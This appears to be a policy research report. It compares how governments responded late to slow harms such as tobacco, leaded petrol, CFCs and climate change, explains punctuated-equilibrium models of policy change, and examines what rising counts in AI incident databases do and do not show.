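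By November 1998 every state had settled with the tobacco companies, which agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards and make millions of internal documents public. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over tobacco until 2009, 59 years after the first strong evidence. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the bill. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Many of them would have died under any realistic policy, so that figure is an upper limit on the number of deaths caused by the delay.

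The tobacco documents leaked in the 1990s were damaging mainly because four decades of research had already shown the harm cigarettes do. Mississippi's lawyers had also been preparing their case before the documents reached Glantz. The leak and the tobacco executives' testimony were sudden and embarrassing, so someone looking only at the 1990s might see them as the shock that moved policy.

### Why the first shock over leaded petrol failed

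Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died and dozens more went to hospital. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, the manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a national conference. The deaths met all the conditions in Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but leaded petrol was back on sale by the middle of 1926.

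A committee under the Surgeon General examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good reason to ban leaded gasoline. It warned that longer exposure might still do harm and asked for more research, most of which the lead industry paid for over the next forty years. Deaths among workers handling the concentrated additive led to measures against that danger, but not against the slower danger to everyone who breathed exhaust fumes.

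In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Both health research and rules on other pollutants helped get lead out of petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several other pollutants by about 90 per cent, and they chose to do so with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had helped bring leaded petrol to market, now needed unleaded petrol.

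The Environmental Protection Agency ordered many petrol stations to stock unleaded petrol from 1974. In December 1973 it set falling limits on the lead in other petrol, this time on health grounds. Ethyl, the main maker of the lead additive, sued, but lost in 1976.

In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. By then, a national survey had found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. This finding was a statistic rather than a sudden event, but it helped to save the limits. The EPA tightened them instead, and in 1985 it ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent.

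Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or two to three points each. Most of the damage dates from before the mid-1980s. Some other countries took even longer to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, and the last, Algeria, did so only in 2021.

### How far the ozone hole drove the Montreal Protocol

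In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs rise intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any damage. Molina later recalled that they went to policymakers and the press because they saw no other way to get society to act, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, without a disaster to prompt it. It helped that the ban was cheap, since other propellants already worked, many shoppers had stopped buying CFC sprays, and one large manufacturer had given them up in 1975.

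CFCs were harder to phase out in refrigerators, foam and industrial solvents than in spray cans. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan of action on ozone in 1977, and in March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention set out principles but, as UNEP acknowledges, did not require any controls. Twenty countries signed it at the time, and most were slow to ratify it. The United States and its allies had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, which they had largely stopped using, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had.

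Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent. The loss was so unexpected that the team had at first suspected a faulty instrument. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Popular histories such as *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* describe the protocol as a direct response to the British paper.

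That account is incomplete. The Vienna Convention had already given UNEP the authority to start negotiating a protocol, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out, so governments had a forum and a mandate before they knew about the hole. An American environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline for deciding whether to regulate CFCs further. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would support international limits. It thought it could produce substitutes for refrigeration in about five years, but only if regulation created a market for them. Norman's explanation that substitute chemicals were ready is therefore right for spray cans but overstates how ready they were for refrigerators.

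The ozone hole also gave negotiators of the Montreal Protocol less scientific help than people tend to assume, because scientists didn't yet know what had caused it. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later maintained that it had little influence on the talks for that reason. Flights in August and September 1987 tied the hole to chlorine, but researchers didn't announce their first results until about two weeks after the protocol was signed.

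Benedick may have underrated the discovery's effect on people outside the negotiations. Kuthunur quotes Pawan Bhartia, the NASA scientist who presented a satellite image of the hole in 1985, as saying that people "only had to look at a picture" to see the chemistry at work. A 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte estimated that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. UKRI funds the British Antarctic Survey and has an interest in a high estimate. Even so, the estimate implies that governments would have reached an agreement by the late 1990s anyway. The lag from the 1974 paper would then have been 18 to 23 years, similar to tobacco's.

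The ozone hole influenced policy most clearly after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that ozone was also declining over populated areas, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments replaced the treaty's 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. The earlier talks thus led to the treaty and determined most of its design. The hole probably brought the treaty forward by some years and, once scientists understood the cause, made it much stricter.

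There is no good estimate of the harm caused by the thirteen-year lag. The IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with preventing 63 million cases of cataracts, which gives some idea of how much harm a failure to agree would have done. Some of the damage will continue for decades whatever governments do, because CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for 50 years or more. UKRI doesn't expect the ozone layer to recover fully until after 2070.

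### What drew attention to climate change

Climate scientists now think that warming caused by greenhouse gases had exceeded natural variation by the 1960s, according to the University of Maine's *Climate Chronology January 2024* (2024). Nobody could have shown this at the time, but by 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel had estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, which is still close to the standard estimate.

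Congress initially paid little attention to climate change. *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making* (Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) counts two congressional hearings on it between 1969 and 1984, three in 1987, eight in 1988, 21 in 1989, and then about eight a year until 2006. The jump came around the hot, dry summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that warming had begun, so it looks at first glance like the result of a focusing event.

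Three members of the same team tested what drives this kind of attention more formally. Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining media and congressional attention to global climate change, 1969-2005*, measured media attention by counting articles in the *New York Times*, of which they found 4,197, and congressional attention through hearings. They compared these with three possible influences from Kingdon's theory:

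- indicators, for which they used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and an index of extreme weather in the United States;
- events, by which they meant high-profile international ones such as climate conferences;
- feedback from climate science.

Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. This lets researchers test whether a conference is followed by more coverage than they would expect from the existing trend. It also accounts for the fact that newspapers and committees tend to stay with a subject they have taken up, and that the press and Congress influence each other. The model also included party advantage.

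International events, scientific publications and rising carbon dioxide generally increased attention, though their effects differed between the press and Congress. All three increased attention in the *New York Times*. The carbon dioxide result needs some caution because the concentration has risen every year since regular measurements began, which makes its influence hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over the same decades.

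The study found that scheduled diplomacy and accumulating science both helped keep attention on a slow harm, which fits the gradual account at least as well as the sudden one. Climate conferences happen on set dates, but diplomats plan them years ahead and they harm nobody. They therefore fail most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and their effect is not evidence that shocks drive attention.

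Research in other countries mostly agrees. *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2012) analysed coverage in Australia, Germany and India and found that weather affected it much less than international political events and the work of environmental groups did. *Research on the Evolution and Dynamics of Issue Attention* (Fan, 2015) studied more than 5,500 texts from China's *People's Daily* and concluded that attention there responded to politics and foreign pressure rather than to the problem itself.

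More recent evidence suggests a larger role for sudden events. *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* (Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak, 2026) examined 1.2 million articles from 22 European countries. Unusual heat increased climate coverage, most of all when it coincided with an event such as a major climate conference. A heatwave seems to get more climate coverage when the press already has a reason to think about the climate, much as Elmore would expect.

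### Why attention to climate change did not produce an American cap

Attention to climate change led to treaties sooner than to limits on emissions. The framework convention that governments signed in 1992 set no binding targets, much like the earlier Vienna convention on ozone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries targets, but it entered into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The US Senate had already voted to reject any such treaty that did not also commit developing countries.

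The first serious binding rule across many countries was the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in January 2005. Power stations and factories had to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and paid a €40 fine for each tonne without one. Some countries had acted earlier on their own, such as Sweden, which has taxed carbon since 1991. In the 26 years between the academy's report and the European cap, people released roughly as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as in all earlier history.

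Ignorance doesn't explain why Congress has never passed a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Vedlitz and colleagues reviewed 955 testimonies from congressional hearings between 1969 and 2006. Three-quarters of the witnesses wanted policies to limit climate change or adapt to it, and only 7 per cent defended the status quo. Among scientists who took a position, 83 per cent said the planet was warming. In later work, Liu and other researchers pointed to business interests, party loyalty and ideology as the obstacles, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M Scientist* (2015).

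Public doubt about global warming grew just as climate legislation came within reach. In 2007, 62 per cent of Republicans agreed there was solid evidence of warming, but by October 2009 only 35 per cent did (Shorenstein Center, 2012). The House had passed an emissions cap that June, but the Senate never voted on it. Inside Climate News describes how fossil fuel money and allied campaign groups helped change the membership of the House science committee, which had taught legislators about warming since the late 1970s under leaders from both parties.

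How newspapers described the problem may also have mattered. In a sample of 608 articles, Vedlitz and colleagues found that those linking climate change to scientific research had about half the odds of proposing any solution, after controlling for other differences. Articles that linked it to energy had about three times the odds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why tobacco companies found it so useful to keep asking for more research.

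### Whether slow harms are neglected or regulated late

Governments neglected tobacco, lead and climate change in the sense that they paid little attention for years after the evidence was good, but they did eventually act on all three. They may have done less about less famous harms. The United States still has no national cap on greenhouse gas emissions, the clearest gap among these cases, although the EPA has regulated cars and power stations.

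The lags look long beside the 17 months Congress took to act after the Exxon Valdez spill. Part of that contrast depends on the starting date, because counting from the earlier Argo Merchant spill gives a lag slightly longer than the world took to act on CFCs. Sudden harms still have an advantage because a new event can restart the debate, whereas campaigners against a slow harm often have to wait for a lawsuit, a leak or an invention.

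The cases of CFC spray cans and leaded petrol suggest that governments act sooner when a powerful industry has an affordable alternative or its own reason to change. In both cases, regulators acted within about four years of this happening. Cigarette companies never had a substitute they wanted to sell, and clean energy cost more than coal for most of the period since 1979. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and companies may also change their position because they expect regulation, as DuPont partly did.

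Some harms can't be undone, so responding to them late is nearly as bad as never responding. The 1996 US ban on leaded gasoline did not help people who had breathed lead as children in 1960. Government action on gradual disempowerment by AI would likewise do little good if people had already lost their influence.

Some rules against slow harms, once adopted, proved stronger than the usual response to a disaster. Governments have almost completely eliminated leaded petrol for cars and the production of the main CFCs. Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and in 2016 governments extended it to another group of chemicals. Some of the safety rules adopted after the Deepwater Horizon spill, by contrast, lasted only three years. Sudden harms have also produced lasting rules, such as the Oil Pollution Act and the 1962 drug law, so slowness alone doesn't explain the difference.

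Whether a rule lasts probably depends on how it changes the industry it regulates. Once refiners had rebuilt their plants and DuPont had invested in substitutes, hardly anyone stood to profit from bringing back leaded gasoline or CFCs. Oil drillers pay for safety rules on every new well, so they have a continuing reason to oppose them. Cigarette companies also kept their main product, and in January 2025 the federal government withdrew a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes after years of lobbying. American climate rules have been the least stable. They rest largely on a 2007 Supreme Court decision and on the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which the agency moved to revoke in 2025.

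## Why slow pressure can produce sudden policy

A government can do almost nothing about a problem for years and then do a great deal at once, even without a disaster to prompt it. The US Congress revised Social Security in 1939 and made only two minor changes to it over the next eleven years. Two presidents asked for more, advisory commissions supported them, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Then, in August 1950, a new law raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended coverage to far more people. Spending on the programme grew by 3 per cent in the fiscal year before the change, 25 per cent in the next and 37 per cent in the one after that. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003), which describes this case, cites no accident or scandal to explain the timing.

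Seen on its own, the jump in spending could be mistaken for a response to a sudden shock. Even when an incident does come just before a burst of policy, the slow build-up of pressure may have been just as necessary, so the choice between incidents and accumulation is partly a false one.

### How policy gets stuck

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* and called it punctuated equilibrium. They later attributed it to disproportionate information processing, meaning that governments react too little to most of what they learn and too much to the rest.

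*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that legislators usually have enough information, because interest groups, think tanks and government agencies compete to supply it, but too little attention to use it all. An ideal legislature would weight every indicator of a problem by its relevance and reliability, add them up, and adjust policy whenever the total changed. Politicians tend to focus on one or two indicators and neglect the others, so the gap between the rules and reality grows until they can't ignore it, and they rush to catch up. American officials had plenty of evidence of prisoner abuse in Iraq, for example, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs from Abu Ghraib prison came out.

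Institutions cause further delay. Both houses of Congress and the president must normally agree on a law, so weak pressure may produce nothing. Jones and Baumgartner call this resistance "friction". It can fall as pressure rises, because some politicians who would have blocked a modest proposal follow others in supporting action and push for more than the evidence justifies.

Defenders of an existing policy can usually argue that it has proved itself over time. In *Discrediting the Status Quo*, Baumgartner (2012) therefore expects major change mainly when events have discredited the old policy and a credible alternative is available. The second condition is close to Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready.

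The usual analogy is an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, until they slip. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, stress that a violent earthquake results from this build-up, not from a momentary increase in the force on the plates. The analogy slightly overstates the case for the gradual view, because in politics there often is a momentary increase in force, such as an oil spill.

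### The evidence from budgets

If Lindblom was right that governments mostly make small adjustments, and if those adjustments respond to many unrelated causes, changes in spending should form a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones. This follows from the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent influences, none much larger than the others, roughly follows a bell curve.

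Jones and colleagues compared this prediction with 3,024 annual changes in US budget authority, the spending that Congress authorises, from 1947 to 2000. They divided the budget into detailed categories and adjusted for inflation. They found far more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones. In similar data running to 2008, Baumgartner found that the vast majority of changes were between a cut of 5 per cent and a rise of 15 per cent, but some rises exceeded 150 per cent.

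Kurtosis is a measure of how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare, extreme values. The formula is

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²,

where x is each change and μ is the average change. The fourth power makes extreme values count heavily. Suppose a government runs 100 programmes. If half of them grow by 5 per cent and half shrink by 5 per cent, the kurtosis is 1. If 98 stay the same, one grows by 50 per cent and one shrinks by 50 per cent, the kurtosis is 50, although the standard deviation has risen only from 5 to about 7. A bell curve always has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with more frequent extremes have "fat tails".

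| What Jones and colleagues measured | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 |
| Swings in House elections | 3.67 |
| Swings in Senate elections | 4.52 |
| Swings in presidential elections | 5.85 |
| Daily changes in the Dow Jones share index | 7.63 |
| Presidential executive orders | 9.75 |
| *New York Times* stories on political topics | 10.18 |
| Statutes | 23.81 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 |
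| House hearings | 29.28 |
| Federal spending since 1800 | 59.55 |
| Budget authority since 1947 | 85.29 |

Kurtosis broadly rises with friction, as Jones and colleagues predicted. It was higher for budgets, which have to get through Congress, than for elections or markets, where a voter or an investor can act alone. But statutes had lower kurtosis than hearings, which are much easier to arrange. Kurtosis is sensitive to extreme values, and the researchers had to leave out changes above 1,000 per cent because a few of them could dominate the result. When they fitted curves to the tails of the distributions instead, statutes did come out as more prone to jumps than hearings.

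Baumgartner and colleagues found the same tendency in Belgium and Denmark, so the American constitution can't be the whole explanation. In all three countries, kurtosis was higher at later stages of policymaking, where agreement is harder to reach, than at earlier ones.

Jones and Baumgartner also ran simulations to see whether limited attention and friction could produce such patterns. They first combined five artificial indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. When the indicators had equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94. When one indicator had 80 per cent of the weight, as it might for a politician with limited attention, kurtosis rose to 5.65.

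A second simulation sent a random signal to an imaginary government in each of a million periods. The government responded fully only when the pressure passed a threshold. Below that it responded partly or not at all, and the unanswered part carried over to the next period. A signal in the opposite direction could reduce the backlog, as when a problem fades. The responses followed a bell curve without friction, but always had fat tails when friction was appreciable. The real budget figures had an even sharper peak and fatter tails, so friction, at least in this form, doesn't fully account for them.

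### What fat tails don't prove

The budget figures are good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but weaker evidence about why. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that bandwagons and fads, in which politicians copy one another, also produce fat tails. Such copying could start without much built-up pressure.

Jumps in policy may also come from jumps in events. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, points out that fat tails count against incrementalism only if the pressures on government follow a bell curve. They may not if some years are more turbulent than others. Suppose a government always responds in exact proportion to events, and its policy changes have a standard deviation of 2 per cent in nine years out of ten and 10 per cent in the tenth. If each year's changes follow a bell curve, the kurtosis of all the changes together is about 16. Someone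 who thinks shocks drive policy could therefore accept every figure in the table and attribute the jumps to shocks.

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that all the institutions in a country face the same events, so turbulence can't easily explain why policy jumps more in some institutions than in others. This is decent evidence that friction matters, but it doesn't show how much of any particular jump came from accumulated pressure.

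Some researchers went further and claimed that budget changes follow a power law, as earthquake sizes do. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke (2019) applied a stricter test to 204 annual changes in US spending. A power law fitted acceptably, but so did other curves with fat tails, so budget changes may resemble earthquakes only in a general way.

Pooling budget changes from all years also hides trends. Segal and Baumgartner put the changes back in chronological order and found that almost 65 per cent belonged to series lasting four years or more. About a fifth of the growing series produced 80 per cent of the increase. In the pooled figures, a programme that grows quickly for six years running looks like several separate jumps instead of a trend.

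For AI, the most serious limitation of budget data is that they only measure spending. A law that requires companies to test their models may cost the government very little and still change the industry. The figure for statutes doesn't solve this, because it is based on the number of laws Congress passed on each topic, regardless of how strict they were.

### A worked example

A toy model shows how a shock and a backlog can combine. Let the policy gap, the distance between the existing rules and the ones the problem calls for, start at 0 and grow by 1 each month. A shock adds 4 units of pressure in the month it happens, and this extra pressure halves every month afterwards. The government passes a rule that closes the gap as soon as total pressure reaches 10. If the shock comes in month s, pressure in any month t from then on is

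P(t) = t + 4 × (½)^(t − s).

The numbers are invented, and a month could just as well be a year.

| Month of the shock | Pressure in that month | Month the rule passes | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

A shock in month 2 raises pressure to 6. Pressure then drops to 5, because the shock fades faster than the gap grows, and by month 10 the shock contributes less than 0.02. The rule passes exactly when it would have passed without the shock. If the same shock comes in month 7 instead, the rule passes at once. The shock then determines the date, but 7 of the 11 units of pressure were there before it.

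Identical shocks in months 5 and 6 have completely different results. This may partly explain why Congress remained deadlocked on liability after the Argo Merchant spill but not after the Exxon Valdez spill, which was also larger. Deegan's *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making* presents a more detailed model of disaster policy to explain why equally large events have such unequal effects. In the model, damage and the strength of the groups demanding change both build up over time. The model also includes a rival coalition of people whom a new policy would hurt.

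Adding such opponents to the toy model can delay or prevent the rule. If AI companies gain influence as the gap grows, the threshold will rise too. Suppose it starts at 10 and rises by half a unit a month. Without a shock, the rule now comes in month 20. If the threshold rises as fast as the gap, the rule never comes without a shock, and a shock of 4 isn't enough to trigger it.

The conclusion that accumulation matters more than shocks also depends on the gap continuing to grow. If pressure levels off at 7, a rule passes only because a shock adds 4. The fourteen-year deadlock over oil spills could be an example. Several shocks in quick succession can also contribute more than the accumulated pressure. If one shock occurs in each of months 2, 3 and 4, the rule passes in month 4, and the shocks supply 7 of the 11 units. The AI incidents of 2026 may be such a cluster, but adding the shocks together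 probably overstates their effect, since Alexandrova found that European leaders were less likely to mention each event in years with more events.

With a lower threshold, policy changes in small steps instead of bursts. At a threshold of 2, the same government passes a modest rule every two months, roughly as Lindblom described. Jones and Baumgartner expect federalism to make policy changes less abrupt because it weakens the coalitions that block change. The steady run of state chatbot laws and the delays in Congress could therefore reflect similar pressure on governments with different thresholds.

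Some evidence suggests that the pressure needed to change policy varies over time. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (2019) studied 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that economic crises made large policy changes rarer in areas remote from the economy, but more extreme when they did happen. A backlog of problems that builds up while leaders are busy with the economy would have this effect. *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* (Lewallen, 2024) argues that changes to Congress in the 1990s increased partisanship and disrupted the routines that produced small adjustments. If so, Congress may now be more likely to let problems build up.

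### Why the effect of a shock fades

In the model, the extra pressure from a shock decays because public attention fades. Downs's 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology", describes the full pattern, which Downs called the issue-attention cycle.

At first a problem worries only experts and interest groups, even though conditions may already be very bad. Then one or more dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn how much they would have to give up to solve it, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Attention then declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue usually draws their interest. The problem ends up in what Downs called a "prolonged limbo", where it occasionally regains attention.

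AI seems likely to follow this cycle because many people who fear it also find it useful. They would lose some of that benefit under a strict rule, but they would probably notice the loss only after the first alarm.

Downs thought that agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm often survive it, and that the issue tends to get more attention afterwards than one the public has never noticed. Assuming that a shock loses half its force every month may therefore be too pessimistic. If it loses only a tenth of its remaining force each month, a shock in month 2 brings the rule forward from month 10 to month 8. Early shocks that seem to have had no effect may have helped if somebody kept drawing attention to the issue.

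### How the threshold model could be wrong

A threshold model explains the past too easily, because we can infer that pressure was already high if a law follows a shock and too low if none does. Nobody can observe the policy gap directly, and Baumgartner and colleagues concede that there is no standard for assessing how severe a social problem is. The statistical notebook *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series* similarly argues that finding a power law is weak evidence for a favoured mechanism when other mechanisms also produce one, so researchers need to look for consequences that the rival mechanisms don't share.

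Researchers could test the threshold model on AI policy by measuring political pressure in each US state before the next shock. They might count bills, cosponsors, committee votes, lawsuits and complaints, and publish in advance how they will combine them. A shock that makes national news reaches every state at once, but prior pressure differs between states. If the model is right, the states with the most prior pressure should act soon after the shock, and many of the others shouldn't act at all. If states with no earlier bills are just as likely to act, prior pressure matters much less than the model implies.

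A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because states with many AI bills may simply have legislatures more inclined to regulate, which would respond more strongly to a shock whatever the backlog. Comparing the same state's reactions to similar shocks a year or two apart would help separate the two explanations, as long as the same party stayed in power.

The model can also be tested against the scope of new rules. In the model, a rule closes the whole gap, so its scope should depend more on how long the government has waited than on how bad the latest event was. The 1950 Social Security law fits, and so does the 1962 drug law, whose main requirement came from Kefauver's earlier campaign. But both are famous cases, so a fair test would need a wider sample. If the scope of laws matched the severity of the shocks before them, regardless of the wait, the shocks would be the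 main cause.

Some major rules should also pass in quiet periods, because the gap has grown wide enough. If none did over many years, that would suggest that pressure levels off below the threshold and that governments need a shock to cross it.

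## What the growing count of AI incidents shows

The number of AI incidents reported each year is one possible measure of the pressure for AI rules, and it is rising quickly. The rise is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the number also depends on how many people use AI and how closely journalists are watching.

### Who keeps count

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and human editors decide whether each one describes harm or near harm in which AI played a part. According to Stanford HAI, its yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025. Editors added 365 entries between November 2025 and July 2026, though some are about events from years earlier.

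The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software instead. Its monitor gathers news articles from around the world and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models then pick out incidents, in which AI did harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. In the six months to January 2026, the monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's rate for 2025. By mid-September, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

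A third record, the AIAAIC Repository, also has human editors. It covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three records define an incident differently. If an AI agent almost wiped a hospital's files, the AI Incident Database could list it as an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard. AIAAIC's definition requires "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", so a harm that builds up slowly would not count as an incident.

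### How incidents can double while AI gets safer

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat AI incidents as epidemiologists treat cases of a disease. When reported flu cases rise, a health agency has to ask whether people are more likely to catch flu, whether there are more people to catch it, or whether doctors are testing more. AI incidents raise the same three possibilities:

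recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

Suppose that recorded incidents double in a year while use triples.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 million | 3 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 100 | 67 |
| True incidents per million uses, if the record catches half in both years | 200 | 133 |
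| True incidents per million uses, if the record catches half and then a quarter | 200 | 267 |

AI has become a third less dangerous per use if the record includes the same share of incidents in both years, but a third more dangerous if that share fell by half. Nobody knows the true share, so the count alone can't show whether the danger per use is rising or falling.

A falling rate would be only partly reassuring. Twice as many people would still have been harmed, and they could complain, sue and write to their representatives. Similarly, if the chance of a catastrophe per use fell by a third while use tripled, the overall chance would roughly double. Lawmakers therefore need to know both the rate and the total.

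Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where researchers can check AI incident counts against better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, as well as how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

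Part of the mismatch arises because the database also counted Tesla crashes and some accidents outside California. But it did not show several shifts that stood out in the state's reports, including one in early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of self-driving incidents hardly changed, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant. If the true rate were constant, a trend at least that strong would appear about 27 per cent of the time.

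AI as a whole has no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of incidents with AI usage and found that incidents per use were falling. However, it suggests that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts judge what phase each type of harm has reached, much as health agencies did during COVID-19. Their six phases run from no recorded cases, through rapid expansion, to harm that is rare because controls work. They tried this on 296 deepfake incidents, using the popularity of deepfake software as a rough measure of use. The risk appeared to jump in March 2022 and stay high for the next 43 months. Under their statistical rules, this period counted as "mitigated", but they changed the label to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown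 that any intervention reduced the problem overall. The change is reasonable, but it shows how much the method depends on judgement.

### What the records miss and what they count twice

Outsiders find most of the incidents that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, excluding scams and deliberate misuse. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed 95 per cent of them, and companies' own monitoring revealed 5 per cent. Companies probably find and fix many other failures without telling anyone. Press coverage also favours large, English-speaking AI companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes.

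The databases show a growing count of AI incidents, but in a survey of business leaders, the share of organisations reporting an incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Among those that did report one, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, so incidents may have become more frequent at organisations that were already having them. The survey did not cover China, and it relies on managers knowing about failures and admitting to them.

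Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo led to a search for earlier cases there. Editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Editors had added 108 entries between November and January, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, so the Kosovo search accounts for more than a third of the increase.

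New laws can also add to the count, because officials create more public records of a harm when they respond to it more vigorously. Two entries in the later batch are prosecutions under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent. Several others are court sanctions against lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD. Its software adds articles to an existing event for four days, and the OECD warns that the software will probably file later ones as separate events. A story that stays in the news for weeks may therefore count several times. The software can also merge unrelated events, as in a September entry that combines the Hugging Face breach with a copyright lawsuit. The AI Incident Database and the OECD draw on many of the same news stories, according to *A pragmatic classification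 framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so adding their totals would count some events twice.

Even careful editors have no agreed way to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In the latest batch, two scams involving pictures of missing dogs in Florida count as two incidents, while Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users counts as one.

The OECD's hazard counts are even harder to interpret. The hazards listed for September 2026 include a bank chief executive's warning about job losses, a Beijing conference's call for dialogue on military AI, and an argument about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. A rise in hazards could therefore mean only that more people are talking publicly about AI. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries since, which makes long-term comparisons uncertain.

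A looser definition of an incident could sharply raise any of these totals. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a September Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had seen at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm. If the AI Incident Database listed each of these separately, its total would grow at least tenfold, even if AI had become no more dangerous.

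### Mostly fakes, scams and invented citations

The latest batch gives a rough idea of what the AI Incident Database contains, but Atherton warns against treating the groups as measures of how common each harm is.

| Kind of harm | Entries added, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
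| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Other misuse of people's images, voices or private data | 12 |
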